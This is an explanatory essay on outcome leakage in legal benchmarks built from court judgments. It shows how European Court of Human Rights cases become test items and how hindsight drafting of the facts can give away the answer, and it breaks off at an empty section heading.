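# Outcome leakage in legal and normative benchmarks: how the writing of source texts gives away the answer

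## How a court judgment becomes a test question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The questions in a normative benchmark are about what is lawful, permitted, right or wrong, such as whether a state denied someone a fair trial or whether an engineer acted ethically. Writing such questions from scratch is slow, so many builders take them from existing texts that come with an answer, mainly court judgments.

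Whoever wrote the text usually knew the answer at the time, and so did whoever chose the case or added the headings. Outcome leakage occurs when this knowledge leaves signs of the answer in a test item's text. A model that picks up on these signs can score well while doing little or no legal reasoning.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a useful example because it publishes its judgments together with some of the documents that preceded them. It hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects civil and political rights. Researchers also often use its cases to study legal judgment prediction, the task of having a program output a court's decision from a text about the case. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers, of which at least 27 dealt with Strasbourg and 78 with China.

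### The parts of a judgment

Rule 74 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) lists what a judgment must contain. Leaving aside names, dates and costs, the text falls into four parts, which Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, describe in detail:

- The procedure traces the case through the Court, from the day the applicant lodged it.
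- The facts cover what happened to the applicant, including any proceedings in the national courts, and then the national law that bears on the case.
- The law takes each alleged violation in turn. It summarises what the two sides argued and then gives the Court's own reasoning.
- The operative provisions are the ruling: there has, or has not, been a violation of a given article.

The Court writes all of this, the facts included, though in most cases it leans on what the national courts had already established.

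Because the headings are fixed, a script can turn the judgments into test questions. It downloads them from HUDOC, the Court's public database, and keeps the ones in English. It then splits each one with regular expressions, search patterns that can find a heading and take everything up to the next. The facts become the input, and the ruling becomes the label, meaning the answer recorded for the item. The script removes the ruling from the text that the model will read. Each resulting question has the form "given these facts, did the state violate the Convention?"

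Builders differ over the law section. Aletras and colleagues let their program read parts of it. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021), in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, kept the equivalent section of Swiss judgments out, on the ground that a prediction is worth little once the reasoning exists. Court clerks told them that the reasoning takes about 85 percent of the time spent drafting a decision, the facts 10 percent and the outcome 5. (In criminal cases the facts take closer to half.)

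Labelling a judgment requires choices, since rulings are rarely a plain yes or no. An applicant may complain under three articles and win on one. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues marked a Strasbourg case "violation" if the Court found a violation of at least one article. Niklaus and colleagues started with six kinds of Swiss outcome. They dropped appeals that the court had turned away on formal grounds or written off as redundant, as well as those where the main request received both an approval and a dismissal. They counted partial wins and losses as full ones. This reduced the dataset from 141,607 cases to 85,268, each labelled either approval or dismissal.

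### One application, from form to judgment

A judgment's statement of facts is the last of several accounts of the same events, and other people wrote the earlier ones. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Hussein v. Türkiye* (2025) followed a complaint lodged on 8 April 2022 by a Syrian national living in Mersin, who said the Turkish courts had not given sufficient reasons for their decisions.

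**Lodging.** The first document is the application form, which the applicant or a lawyer fills in. Under Rule 47, it must contain a concise statement of the facts, the alleged violations with the arguments for them, and an explanation of how the application meets the admissibility criteria. The main criteria are that the applicant has exhausted the remedies available at home and has applied within four months of the final national decision. The applicant attaches copies of the national decisions and may add up to 20 pages. The European Court of Human Rights normally does not examine an application that breaks this rule. According to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), the Court closed 8,300 files administratively in 2025, 93 percent of them for this reason.

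**The single-judge filter.** Where the applicant's own papers are enough to show that the application is inadmissible, one judge can reject it, and there is no appeal. The document at this stage is a decision with summary reasons, which the Court sends to the applicant. Most applications end here. In 2025 the Court assigned 31,800 new applications to its judges, and single judges disposed of 27,488. (These are totals for the year. Some of the applications rejected in 2025 had arrived earlier.)

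**Communication.** The rest go to a committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven. The judges may still reject an application at once. Otherwise, under Rule 54, the Court notifies the government and invites it to respond. This step produces the communicated case, the most important document for the rest of the subject. It is the Court's summary of the application, with questions to the government, and the Court publishes it before judgment. Lawyers in the Registry, the Court's permanent staff, write it. They select and condense the applicant's submissions and, where necessary, translate them into English or French (Nikitina, 2022, *Case Communication at the European Court of Human Rights*).

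Nikitina examined 195 communicated cases, all freedom-of-expression complaints against Russia, and found two main templates. One opens with "Subject matter of the case" and by her counts averages about 560 words. The other, headed "Statement of facts", averages about 2,150. She found no clear reason why a lawyer would choose one over the other. The questions that follow can be direct. In a Hungarian case that Medvedeva and colleagues cite, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

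A communicated case gives the applicant's version of the facts, since the government has not yet answered. The Court often publishes it years before the judgment, and HUDOC holds communicated cases from 2000 onwards. Communicated cases and judgments do not always correspond one to one. The Court may communicate several applications together and decide them separately, or communicate them separately and decide them together, and repetitive cases may have no communicated case at all.

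Next the two sides write their observations, the government first and the applicant in reply. The European Court of Human Rights tells them to answer every question it has put and to confine their arguments to those questions. Outsiders may read these pleadings, but according to the Court's *How the Court works*, anyone who wants to consult a file has to apply through an online form, which makes collecting ten thousand of them impractical. Aletras and colleagues say they worked from judgments because they had no access to applications and briefs.

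**Admissibility.** An application at this stage may still be found inadmissible. The Rules allow the Chamber to communicate the application first and then decide admissibility and merits together, and the European Court of Human Rights says in its guide for lawyers that this happens in most cases that pass the admissibility test. There is therefore usually no separate document for this stage, and the admissibility finding appears in the judgment. Some descriptions of the procedure, including Nikitina's, instead put the admissibility ruling before communication. Some cases never reach judgment because the parties settle (1,074 applications in 2025) or because the government admits the violation and offers redress (174).

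**Judgment.** A judge rapporteur, who is responsible for examining the file, supplies reports and drafts, and the committee or Chamber adopts the final text. In *Hussein*, the committee adopted it on 16 December 2025, three years and eight months after the application. That was fairly quick compared with *Zyberi v. Albania* (2026), where the judgment came almost ten years after the application and about five years after the applicant's death. By the time of judgment, the European Court of Human Rights has heard from both sides, so the facts in the judgment can differ considerably from those in the communicated case, even though the two texts are similar in length (about 2,000 words against 1,800 in Medvedeva and colleagues' sample).

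The European Court of Human Rights delivered 914 judgments in 2025, covering 7,011 applications. According to its *Statistics* (2026), it decided 26,894 applications between January and October 2026, about one in seven of which ended in a judgment. The test questions come from the applications that end in a judgment.

### The main datasets

Four collections come up again and again.

- CAIL2018 holds more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, each with the charges, the relevant articles of law and the prison term.
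- LexGLUE, a set of English-language legal tests that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, includes two Strasbourg tasks: from the facts of a case, a model must name the articles that the Court found violated, or the articles that the applicant invoked.
- ILDC, the Indian Legal Documents Corpus of 2021, has about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India, with the final decision cut from the text and kept as the label.
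- Swiss-Judgment-Prediction contains the 85,268 Federal Supreme Court cases already mentioned, from 2000 to 2020, in German, French and Italian.

### How researchers score the answers

Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, means very little on its own because courts do not split their rulings evenly. The Council of Europe reported in *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* that 816 of the 914 Strasbourg judgments in 2025 found at least one violation. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right 89 percent of the time. The score obtained by always giving the most common answer is called the majority baseline.

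A program cannot easily get a high macro-F1 score by always giving the most common answer. In an invented set of ten cases, eight are labeled "violation" and two "no violation". Program A always answers "violation". Program B distinguishes between the two kinds of case but makes some mistakes.

| Invented cases | Label | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | violation | violation | violation |
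| 7 and 8 | violation | violation | no violation |
| 9 and 10 | no violation | violation | no violation |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Macro-F1** | | 0.44 | 0.76 |

For each answer, precision is the share of the program's predictions of that answer that match the label, and recall is the share of cases with that label that the program found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high. For "violation", Program A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. It found none of the "no violation" cases, so its F1 for that answer is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.44, so the two "no violation" cases count as much as the eight "violation" cases. Program B has F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.67, which average to 0.76.

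The Swiss data show the same thing on a larger scale. On the German-language cases, always answering "dismissal" gives an accuracy of 80.3 percent and a macro-F1 of 0.445. The best model that Niklaus and colleagues trained had a lower accuracy, 77.1 percent, but a higher macro-F1, 0.685.

The baseline also depends on how the builder assembled the set. Aletras and colleagues picked equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases, which lowers the baseline to 50 percent. Medvedeva and colleagues counted applications as "no violation" if they failed on their merits at the admissibility stage, and the baseline for their 2019 test cases is 58 percent. An accuracy of 75 percent would be respectable on either set but poor on the Court's actual output for 2025.

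### From court prediction to testing language models

Courts publish thousands of authoritative answers to hard legal questions, free and in a standard layout. Test builders would otherwise have to pay lawyers for these answers. Medvedeva and McBride link the growth of the field to improvements in machine learning, its growing popularity, and policies that encourage courts to publish their case law. They add that a ready-made dataset attracts people who want to beat the previous score on it.

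Researchers had to train early systems on one part of a dataset before testing them on another. A general-purpose language model can be tested without that training. The tester gives it the facts, asks for the ruling and compares the reply with the label, so collections made for court prediction could serve almost unchanged as tests of legal ability. Chalkidis tested ChatGPT on LexGLUE in 2023.

Builders of moral benchmarks often work the same way. They pair a written story with a recorded verdict from either an ethics board or the readers of an online forum.

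## What counts as outcome leakage

Any good account of a case helps a reader guess how it ended, because courts decide cases on their facts. A definition of outcome leakage therefore has to distinguish the clues that a text should give a model from those it should not.

The same problem occurs throughout machine learning. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as using information about the target that should not be "legitimately available" to the program. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sorted such errors into eight types and collected reports of them affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. One type is the use of illegitimate inputs. DataEval's guide to these types, *Data Leakage*, notes that Kapoor and Narayanan did not subdivide it because only someone who knows the field can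 judge which inputs are legitimate. For court decisions, a natural candidate for legitimate input is whatever the decision-maker had before deciding.

### The formula

Let R be the record, meaning everything the decision-maker had before deciding, such as the application, the pleadings and the evidence. Let Y be the decision and T the text that the model reads. T leaks if a person who already knew all of R could still learn something about Y by reading T:

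I(T; Y | R) > 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The upright bar means "given". Written out, the quantity is

I(T; Y | R) = H(Y | R) − H(Y | R, T)

where H is uncertainty, counted in bits. H(Y | R) is how unsure a perfect reader of the record would still be about the decision. H(Y | R, T) is how unsure the same reader would be after also reading the test text. If someone who did not know the decision wrote T from the record alone, the two are equal and the difference is zero. The author of a judgment did know it.

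In a hypothetical example, a tribunal hears 1,000 claims with records so similar that a careful reader would give each claim a 60 percent chance of failing. The tribunal decides the claims and then writes up the facts. The phrase "failed to show" appears in 30 percent of its accounts of lost claims and 5 percent of its accounts of won ones.

| 1,000 invented claims | Lost | Won | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
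| Account contains "failed to show" | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Account does not contain it | 420 | 380 | 52.5% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |

In the accounts that contain it, the phrase alone raises the chance of a loss from 60 to 90 percent, which nearly settles the outcome. Averaged over all the claims, it removes only about 0.08 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty, because four accounts in five do not contain it.

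If the phrase were the only clue, it would not improve a program's accuracy. A loss is the better guess whether or not the phrase appears, so the program would answer "lost" every time and score 60 percent, as before. Suppose a second phrase that favors a win, such as "the tribunal accepted", appears in 30 percent of the winning accounts and 5 percent of the losing ones, independently of the first phrase. A program that answers "won" when it finds only the second phrase, and "lost" otherwise, scores 69 percent. Small leaks add up, and a cue that does not improve accuracy alone may still be one of them.

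Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, distinguish explicit from implicit leakage. They studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Leakage is explicit when the text states the result, for instance that the tribunal struck out a claim. It is implicit when the wording only makes sense after a decision, as when the text says that evidence was "not accepted" or that a party "failed to establish" something.

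The boundary of implicit leakage is unclear. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently judged 30 three-word phrases for Watson and colleagues, and they agreed on whether a phrase leaked only 73 percent of the time. The team's automated audit marked "unauthorised deduction from" as leakage, but "unauthorised deduction from wages" is also the ordinary name of a type of claim, and a claimant could well write it on the claim form. Under the formula, the phrase leaks only if it appears in accounts of won claims more often than expected from the record.

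### When the record already settles the case

The formula misses a second kind of help, in which the text states an answer that the record already determines. Suppose a worker filed a claim one day late and the rule allows no exceptions. The record completely determines the decision, so H(Y | R) is zero. I(T; Y | R) is therefore also zero, even if T ends with the words "the claim fails".

For a subtler case, suppose the record runs to 400 pages, nearly all of them about alleged discrimination, with the filing date on page 212. The judge notices the date, rejects the claim as late and writes a three-line account of the facts that gives the deadline and the filing date. A model compares the two dates and answers correctly. Everything in the account was also in the record, but the judge had already done the hard part by finding the two dates.

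In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that fits this situation, called usable information, which depends on the reader. Let V be a class of programs, for example all models of a certain design. The usable information that a text X holds about Y, written I_V(X → Y), is how much better the best program in V can predict Y with X than without it. An encrypted message holds as much ordinary information as the plain one, but a program that cannot break the code can use none of it. Processing a text never adds ordinary information about Y, but it can add usable information, as decryption and a judge's summary do. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure in 2022 to express how hard a language dataset is for a given model.

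In this notation, the summary of the late claim has

I_V(T → Y) > I_V(R → Y)

although I(T; Y | R) is zero.

Outcome leakage can therefore mislead people in two ways. They may take a score as evidence that a model can predict decisions, when the model relied on signs that did not exist before the decision. They may also take a score as evidence of legal reasoning, when the writer of the text had already picked out the facts that matter. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) describes the inputs of court-prediction models as "a small subset of highly curated data" compared with what a judge sees.

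Reasoning done in advance inflates some models' scores more than others. A model that can find page 212 by itself gains little from the summary. The inflation from false forecasting doesn't shrink as models get better at reading the record, because the sign was never in the record.

Medvedeva and McBride discuss a decision tree that Collenette and colleagues built for complaints about unfair trials, using the factors that the Strasbourg court considers. To get a result for a new case, the user has to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. The program then combines the answers, so the user's input already contains part of the decision.

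### Identification, categorisation and forecasting

Whether a text leaks also depends on the task. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separated three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction:

- Outcome identification means finding the decision in the full text of a judgment.
- Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting judgments by their result, using other parts of the text, such as the facts.
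- Outcome forecasting means stating the decision from documents that existed before it.

Including the verdict in the input is not leakage in outcome identification, because the task is to find the verdict in the text. This can be difficult because many courts write their rulings in free prose. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) set out to count how many published eviction cases ended in an eviction, which legal scholars had been doing by hand. Searching the ruling for words such as *ontruiming* (eviction) gave the correct outcome for 86 percent of 912 judgments, with errors on sentences like "at this point, eviction is not necessary". A trained classifier reached 92 percent on 350 test cases.

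Categorisation has uses too. In their study of pending Strasbourg applications, Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that it may show which factors and arguments go with which results. But a categorisation score is misleading when it is reported as a measure of forecasting. Training on old cases and testing on newer ones does not turn categorisation into forecasting. Medvedeva and colleagues make this point about their own earlier work, in which the program had not seen the newer cases but the Court had written the texts after deciding them.

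Medvedeva and McBride allow a forecasting system to be trained on judgments or anything else, provided that the test uses only material from before the decision. Of the 171 papers they reviewed, 12 used suitable data, and only seven of those worked from text. A few others were impossible to classify. One paper on construction disputes used "the value of the claim" as an input, which was available in advance if it meant the sum the claimant asked for, but may have revealed part of the result if it meant the sum determined during the proceedings.

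### The verdict is usually not in the input

According to Medvedeva and McBride, most of the studies in question rely mainly on the facts section of the judgment. People often summarise the criticism of these studies by saying that researchers give a program the whole judgment, including the verdict, and then credit it with finding the answer. That summary describes outcome identification and is wrong about most of the studies.

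Benchmark builders generally try to keep the outcome out of the input. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, even defended calling their Employment Tribunal task "prediction" because they had "deliberately excluded explicit information about case outcomes" from the input. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, checked for printed answers with a simple keyword search for the names of the possible answers near the start of the text. On a French task that asks for the outcome of a case, with the ruling removed, the search was right 32 percent of the time, no better than the majority baseline. On a Dutch task that asks which of two kinds of document the text is, it was right 96 percent of the time, against a baseline of 50 percent, because the documents usually have their type written at the top.

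Outcomes sometimes remain in the text despite efforts to remove them. Aletras and colleagues left in passages where the Court's arguments referred to the outcome, an extraction problem that Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) later corrected. Watson and colleagues reused the case summaries of Xie and colleagues, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the result. At least one of two expert annotators still found that the summary gave away the outcome for 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

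The wording of a facts section and the choice of what to mention in it also help a model predict the outcome, and both are much harder to remove than a stated verdict. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem with their own inputs in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights Cases*. They write that courts usually do not finish the statement of facts until they know the outcome, so the task is retrospective classification. They still consider the data useful for developing models that analyse legal text.

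### Memorisation and annotation artefacts

A model can also give the right answer because its training data included the decision or commentary on it. This is memorisation, which is separate from outcome leakage because it depends on the model's training rather than on how the source text is written. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from programming, where GPT-4 could solve most problems on the contest site Codeforces from before September 2021, when its training data ended, but not later ones.

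Outcome leakage and memorisation can occur separately. The wording of a communicated case cannot leak the outcome, because the Court publishes it before judgment, but a model may recognise the applicant's name and recall how the case ended. The phrase "failed to show" helps even a model that has never seen the case, and it would help a human reader just as much. Old, famous judgments are likely to have both problems.

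Annotation artefacts resemble outcome leakage more closely. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues described them in 2018, in datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers were given a sentence and asked to write three more: one that must be true if the first is, one that might be true, and one that contradicts it. The workers developed habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" in contradictions. On one of the datasets, a program given only the new sentence chose the right label about 67 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

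Like judges, the workers knew the answer when they wrote. But there was no earlier decision, and no record on which anyone had made it, so nothing corresponds to R in the formula. A builder who finds annotation artefacts can pay for better sentences, while one who finds outcome leakage in a ten-year-old judgment has to locate a document from before the decision or edit a text whose author knew the result.

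### What the proceedings add

Models usually do worse on early documents than on judgments. Some of this gap is not due to leakage, because the judgment also draws on the government's reply and so gives the model both parties' arguments. Watson and colleagues make this point about any comparison with pre-decision documents, where the score may fall because legally relevant information is missing as well as because the leakage is gone.

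The formula can separate the two, at least on paper. Let E be the early document, which forms part of the full record R. Then

I(R, T; Y | E) = I(R; Y | E) + I(T; Y | R)

The left side is all the information about the outcome that the rest of the record and the judgment's text together can add to the early document. On the right, I(R; Y | E) is what the proceedings revealed, and I(T; Y | R) is the leakage. An experiment that compares only E with T yields a single gap and cannot split it into these two parts. Splitting it would also require the pleadings and evidence, which researchers rarely have.

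### Hard cases

A party's admission does not count as leakage if it reached the judges before they decided, even if it makes the result almost certain. For example, if the government concedes in its written observations that a detention had no legal basis, that concession belongs to R. But a lawyer forecasting the result when the Court communicated the case could not have known of the concession. A forecasting benchmark therefore has to name a date and treat only information that existed by then as legitimate.

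**A lower court's ruling**, as reported in a Strasbourg or appeal judgment, also belongs to R. It is a fairly weak clue to the later outcome. Medvedeva and McBride cite a study that forecast German tax appeals from the lower courts' decisions and reached an F1 score of only 0.57. The later court's description of the ruling can leak more. "The court dismissed the appeal" is part of the record, but adding "without addressing the applicant's main argument" may already supply half of the finding that the trial was unfair.

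**The name of the respondent state.** Some states lose more often than others, so the name helps a model guess the outcome. This is not leakage, because the name is already on the application form. The judges' names are not leakage either if the court announced the panel in advance. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted outcomes with an average accuracy of 65 percent from the judges' surnames alone. A forecaster may use both cues. But neither is a legal reason to find a violation, so there is reason to remove them from a test of legal reasoning even though they are not leakage.

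*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese lease dispute in which the tenant said he had closed his restaurant and left on 31 May, while the landlord said he was still there on 7 July. The evidence conflicted, and the judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed the rent for June. Is it leakage if the test text states this finding, which was established only at trial, as a fact?

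Whether a court's factual finding counts as leakage depends on what Y is. If the task is to predict how the whole case will end, the finding is part of the decision, and a text that contains it leaks the outcome. If the task is only to apply the law to settled facts, the finding is a premise and belongs in R, but the score is then not evidence of forecasting ability. Many court-prediction papers set only the second task but claim forecasting ability.

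Liu and colleagues tested how much a judge's findings of fact help a model predict the outcomes of 657 Chinese civil cases. The model had to say whether the court granted each claim fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right for 50.7 percent of the claims when it read the parties' evidence and for 55.8 percent when it read the judge's findings. The score rose by eleven points where the defendant had submitted no evidence, but by only about one point where both sides had submitted some. This is surprising, because one would expect the findings to help most where the evidence conflicted. Perhaps a finding in a one-sided case mainly shows whether the judge believed the plaintiff. The true gap may also be wider, because Liu and colleagues had to take the lists of evidence from the judgments, which may already describe the evidence in a way that favours the result.

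## Facts written after the decision

The record of a case may run to thousands of pages and the statement of facts to three or four, so the judge has to leave most of the record out. The judge usually knows the result when choosing what to include. Hindsight drafting means writing the account of the facts after the decision, so that it fits the decision. It doesn't require dishonesty, and much of it is ordinary good writing.

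### How the account comes to fit

**Leaving facts out.** Whether a fact matters depends on the legal question. Leval, an American judge, told an interviewer that he dislikes reading a statement of facts before he knows the legal questions, because he can't yet tell which facts are important. Relevance also depends on the decision. If a court holds that no contract existed, it no longer matters how badly the builder performed it. A guide for Australian judges, the Judicial Commission of NSW's *The architecture of argument*, accepts that judges often discover the case as they write it, but asks them to spare readers the "irrelevant facts" they met on the way. That is sound advice for a judgment but a problem for a test question, because the writer can tell which facts are irrelevant only by knowing the answer. *Narrative in the Legal Text* describes how superfluous details come up before trial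 and then disappear as lawyers and judges attach the remaining facts to legal conclusions.

**Settling disputed facts.** When two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red and the court believes the one who says it was, the court writes in its judgment that the light was red. Juries rarely explain what they found. According to Leubsdorf (2001), in *The Structure of Judicial Opinions*, an American appeal court then assumes the version of the facts most favourable to the winner that the evidence and the judge's instructions allow. A reader can tell from such an account who won the trial, but this is leakage only if the benchmark asks who won the trial.

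A sentence that reads like a factual description can contain a legal conclusion. For example, "He went voluntarily with the officers" gives away the answer if the case is about whether the police detained him. Words such as "abandoned", "promptly" and "consented" work the same way, because they describe what someone did and also indicate that the conduct met a legal test.

**Signalling belief or doubt.** Leubsdorf observes that judges often write "the plaintiff alleges that" to keep their distance from a claim. "Found" and "established" signal that the court believes the claim, and "failed to" implies that the person ought to have acted. These verbs are not reliable signs on their own. "Alleges" can appear whoever wins, because an American court may assume the plaintiff's version is true in order to rule on a defendant's early request to throw the case out.

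### One dispute, written twice

In an invented dispute between a homeowner and a roofer, both sides accept the following:

- The roofer finished a new roof in March. Under the contract he must repair any leak that his work causes within two years, if the owner reports it promptly and lets him inspect it.
- In April another firm bolted a satellite dish to the roof.
- Rain came in during a storm on 9 May. The owner phoned the roofer twice the next day, and he did not call back. She emailed him on 12 May. On 20 May he offered to inspect the roof on the 24th.
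- On 22 May she paid another firm €1,500 to repair it.
- Her surveyor reported that the metal strip around the chimney was loose. His engineer reported that nobody had sealed the bolt holes for the dish. Both defects existed, and each expert blamed the leak on a different one.

The owner sues for the €1,500, and a court could reasonably decide either way. If she wins, the facts might read as follows, with the giveaways in bold:

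> The roofer finished the roof in March and guaranteed his work for two years. On 9 May rain came into the house. The owner **promptly reported** the leak, but the roofer **failed to return** her calls and offered no visit until 20 May. A surveyor **found** that the metal strip around the chimney was loose. The roofer **alleged** that the water had come in elsewhere. On 22 May the owner paid another firm €1,500 for the repair.

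If the roofer wins, they might read like this:

> The roofer finished the roof in March and agreed to repair any leak his work caused, **provided that he could inspect it**. In April **another firm bolted a satellite dish to the roof**. Rain came in during **a storm** on 9 May. An engineer **found** that nobody had sealed the bolt holes. The owner **alleged** that the water had come in through the chimney. On 20 May the roofer offered to inspect the roof, but the owner **went ahead without the inspection** and had another firm repair it.

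| Route | Owner wins | Roofer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Facts left out | The dish, the storm, the inspection clause | The unanswered calls, the loose strip |
| Disputed cause | The reader learns of only one defect, the roofer's | The reader learns of only one defect, the other firm's |
| Legal conclusion in factual words | "promptly reported" (she met a condition of the contract) | "went ahead without the inspection" (she broke one) |
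| Verbs | The surveyor "found", the roofer "alleged" and "failed to" | The engineer "found", the owner "alleged" |

Neither account contains a false sentence. Someone who knew the whole record could not tell from it who had won, but could tell after reading either account.

Changing "found" and "alleged" to "said" would help only a little, because the satellite dish would still be missing from the owner's version. A model can reach the recorded answer without any cue words by reasoning properly from the facts it is given, since the judge has already removed the facts that pointed the other way. Omissions are also the hardest form of leakage to detect, because nothing in the text shows that the dish was left out.

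### What judges say about it

Posner writes in *One Judge's Views* that judges "tend not to be candid about how they decide cases". Patricia Wald, who joined the federal appeals court in Washington in 1979, was an exception. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), she argues that the facts section of an appeal judgment is a story meant to convince the reader that the case came out right, not a neutral summary of what the lower court found. When an appeal judge starts writing, "she knows how the case will come out". Nineteenth-century judges set out each side's claims in detail, but by the 1990s judgments usually gave one account, unless a dissenter supplied another.

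Wald considers this a legitimate part of the job, because nobody can reprint the whole trial record, but she sets limits. Judges cannot override the lower court's findings, and they have to mention strong facts on the other side, although they can put them where they do least damage. She calls deliberate misrepresentation rare. Occasionally a judge changes the result halfway through a draft because "it just won't write". In those cases the facts do constrain the decision, but that doesn't help a benchmark builder, who gets only the final text, where the facts fit the result regardless of which one the judge adjusted.

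Leubsdorf finds that a judge's choice of viewpoint can do much to make the decision seem right. In a criminal appeal, a judge who will uphold the conviction tells a detective story in which the police track down the proof. A judge who will reverse it writes something closer to Kafka's *The Trial*, from the viewpoint of a defendant whom the police manipulated into confessing. Judges can also open with a graphic description of the crime, which makes later complaints about the procedure seem less important.

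Majority and dissenting opinions allow a direct comparison, since both sides have the same record and want different results. Wald describes *Steffan v. Perry* (1994), in which the majority upheld the Navy's dismissal of a midshipman for being gay. The majority's background section begins with two pages of naval regulations before it mentions Joseph Steffan by name. Wald's dissent opens with Steffan's outstanding performance at the Naval Academy, and the regulations come more than a quarter of the way in. The majority put the earlier court rulings in a footnote, while Wald gave them nearly half of her background section.

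In *United States Information Agency v. Krc*, two panels of the same court disagreed about why the agency had removed a gay man from the Foreign Service. The first panel held that the reason was his sexual orientation and not his conduct, so a board limited to misconduct cases had no power to reinstate him. When the case came back with no new evidence, the second panel found that the agency had removed him because of his indiscreet conduct and secret information about him, and ruled against him again. Each panel's finding supported its own ruling.

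Wald dissented in both cases, so she is hardly neutral. Leubsdorf gives a similar example from the Supreme Court. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the majority described the defendant's misdeeds at length before upholding his conviction, while Justice Scalia's dissent said nothing about the facts. These examples show that one record can support very different accounts, but not how often this happens. Cases with dissents are also more contested than most, and probably leave the writer more room in describing the facts. A better test would take several hundred pairs of majority and dissenting opinions, show readers only the facts from each opinion, and ask them which way its author had voted.

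### Evidence that shifts before the verdict

Judges' view of the evidence may also change while they are still deciding. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who acted as judges in an invented libel case. Quest, a software company, sued Jack Smith, an investor who had posted a negative message about the company online shortly before its share price collapsed and it went bankrupt.

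The two sides disagreed on six points. Some were factual, such as whether the message caused the collapse and whether Smith acted out of spite. Others were about law or policy, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

Before hearing of the case, the students rated similar statements in short, unrelated scenarios. Then they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the six points again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 (fully for Smith) to 5 (fully for Quest). They excluded six students who changed sides during the experiment from their main analysis, and the other 48 split 26 to 22 in favour of Quest. They then repeated the experiment with 19 students, five points of dispute and a week between the two sets of ratings.

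| Average support for Quest | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 48 students, same day: decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 48 students, same day: decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| 19 students, a week apart: decided for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| 19 students, a week apart: decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

In the larger experiment the two groups began about half a point apart and ended three points apart. Students' views on all six claims moved towards their verdict. Whether the internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith was spiteful, but students who accepted one of these claims now tended to accept the other. The case had split the students almost evenly, yet three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

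Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the shift came before the verdict or justified it afterwards. They told 30 of the students to delay their verdict until another judge had ruled in a related case. Meanwhile, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the six points. Their ratings had already shifted, and did not shift significantly further after the verdict. Students who have just written down a leaning may have more or less decided, but Holyoak and Simon reply that six of the 30 later switched sides, so the leanings were not always firm.

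Other experiments support them. In one, as Simon et al. describe it, Holyoak and Simon gave students information that bore on a single point. The information produced more verdicts for the side it helped and also shifted opinions on points that had little or nothing to do with it. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports the same pattern in a legal case with complicated facts, whether the evidence was strong or weak. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed with it. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) applies these findings to trials and argues that facts and conclusions influence each other, so that the evidence ends up looking more favourable to the decision than it was.

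This differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. After a dam has burst, for example, the cracks look like an obvious warning. The students' ratings shifted while the outcome was still open, because of their own leaning. The two effects may still be related, since *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) explains hindsight bias as one of several products of the same drive for coherence.

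The smaller experiment had a third session, which measured something close to hindsight bias. A week after the verdict, Holyoak and Simon asked the students to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. This is weak evidence that people forget their original views, because there were only 18 students and the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance.

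Having the facts written before the vote would prevent hindsight bias about the decision, but a drafter who has read the whole file and already leans one way may still interpret the evidence to fit that view and describe it accordingly. The experiments do not show how large this effect is in real judgments, because the participants were students who rated arguments in an invented case instead of writing a statement of facts.

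### Are the Strasbourg facts an exception?

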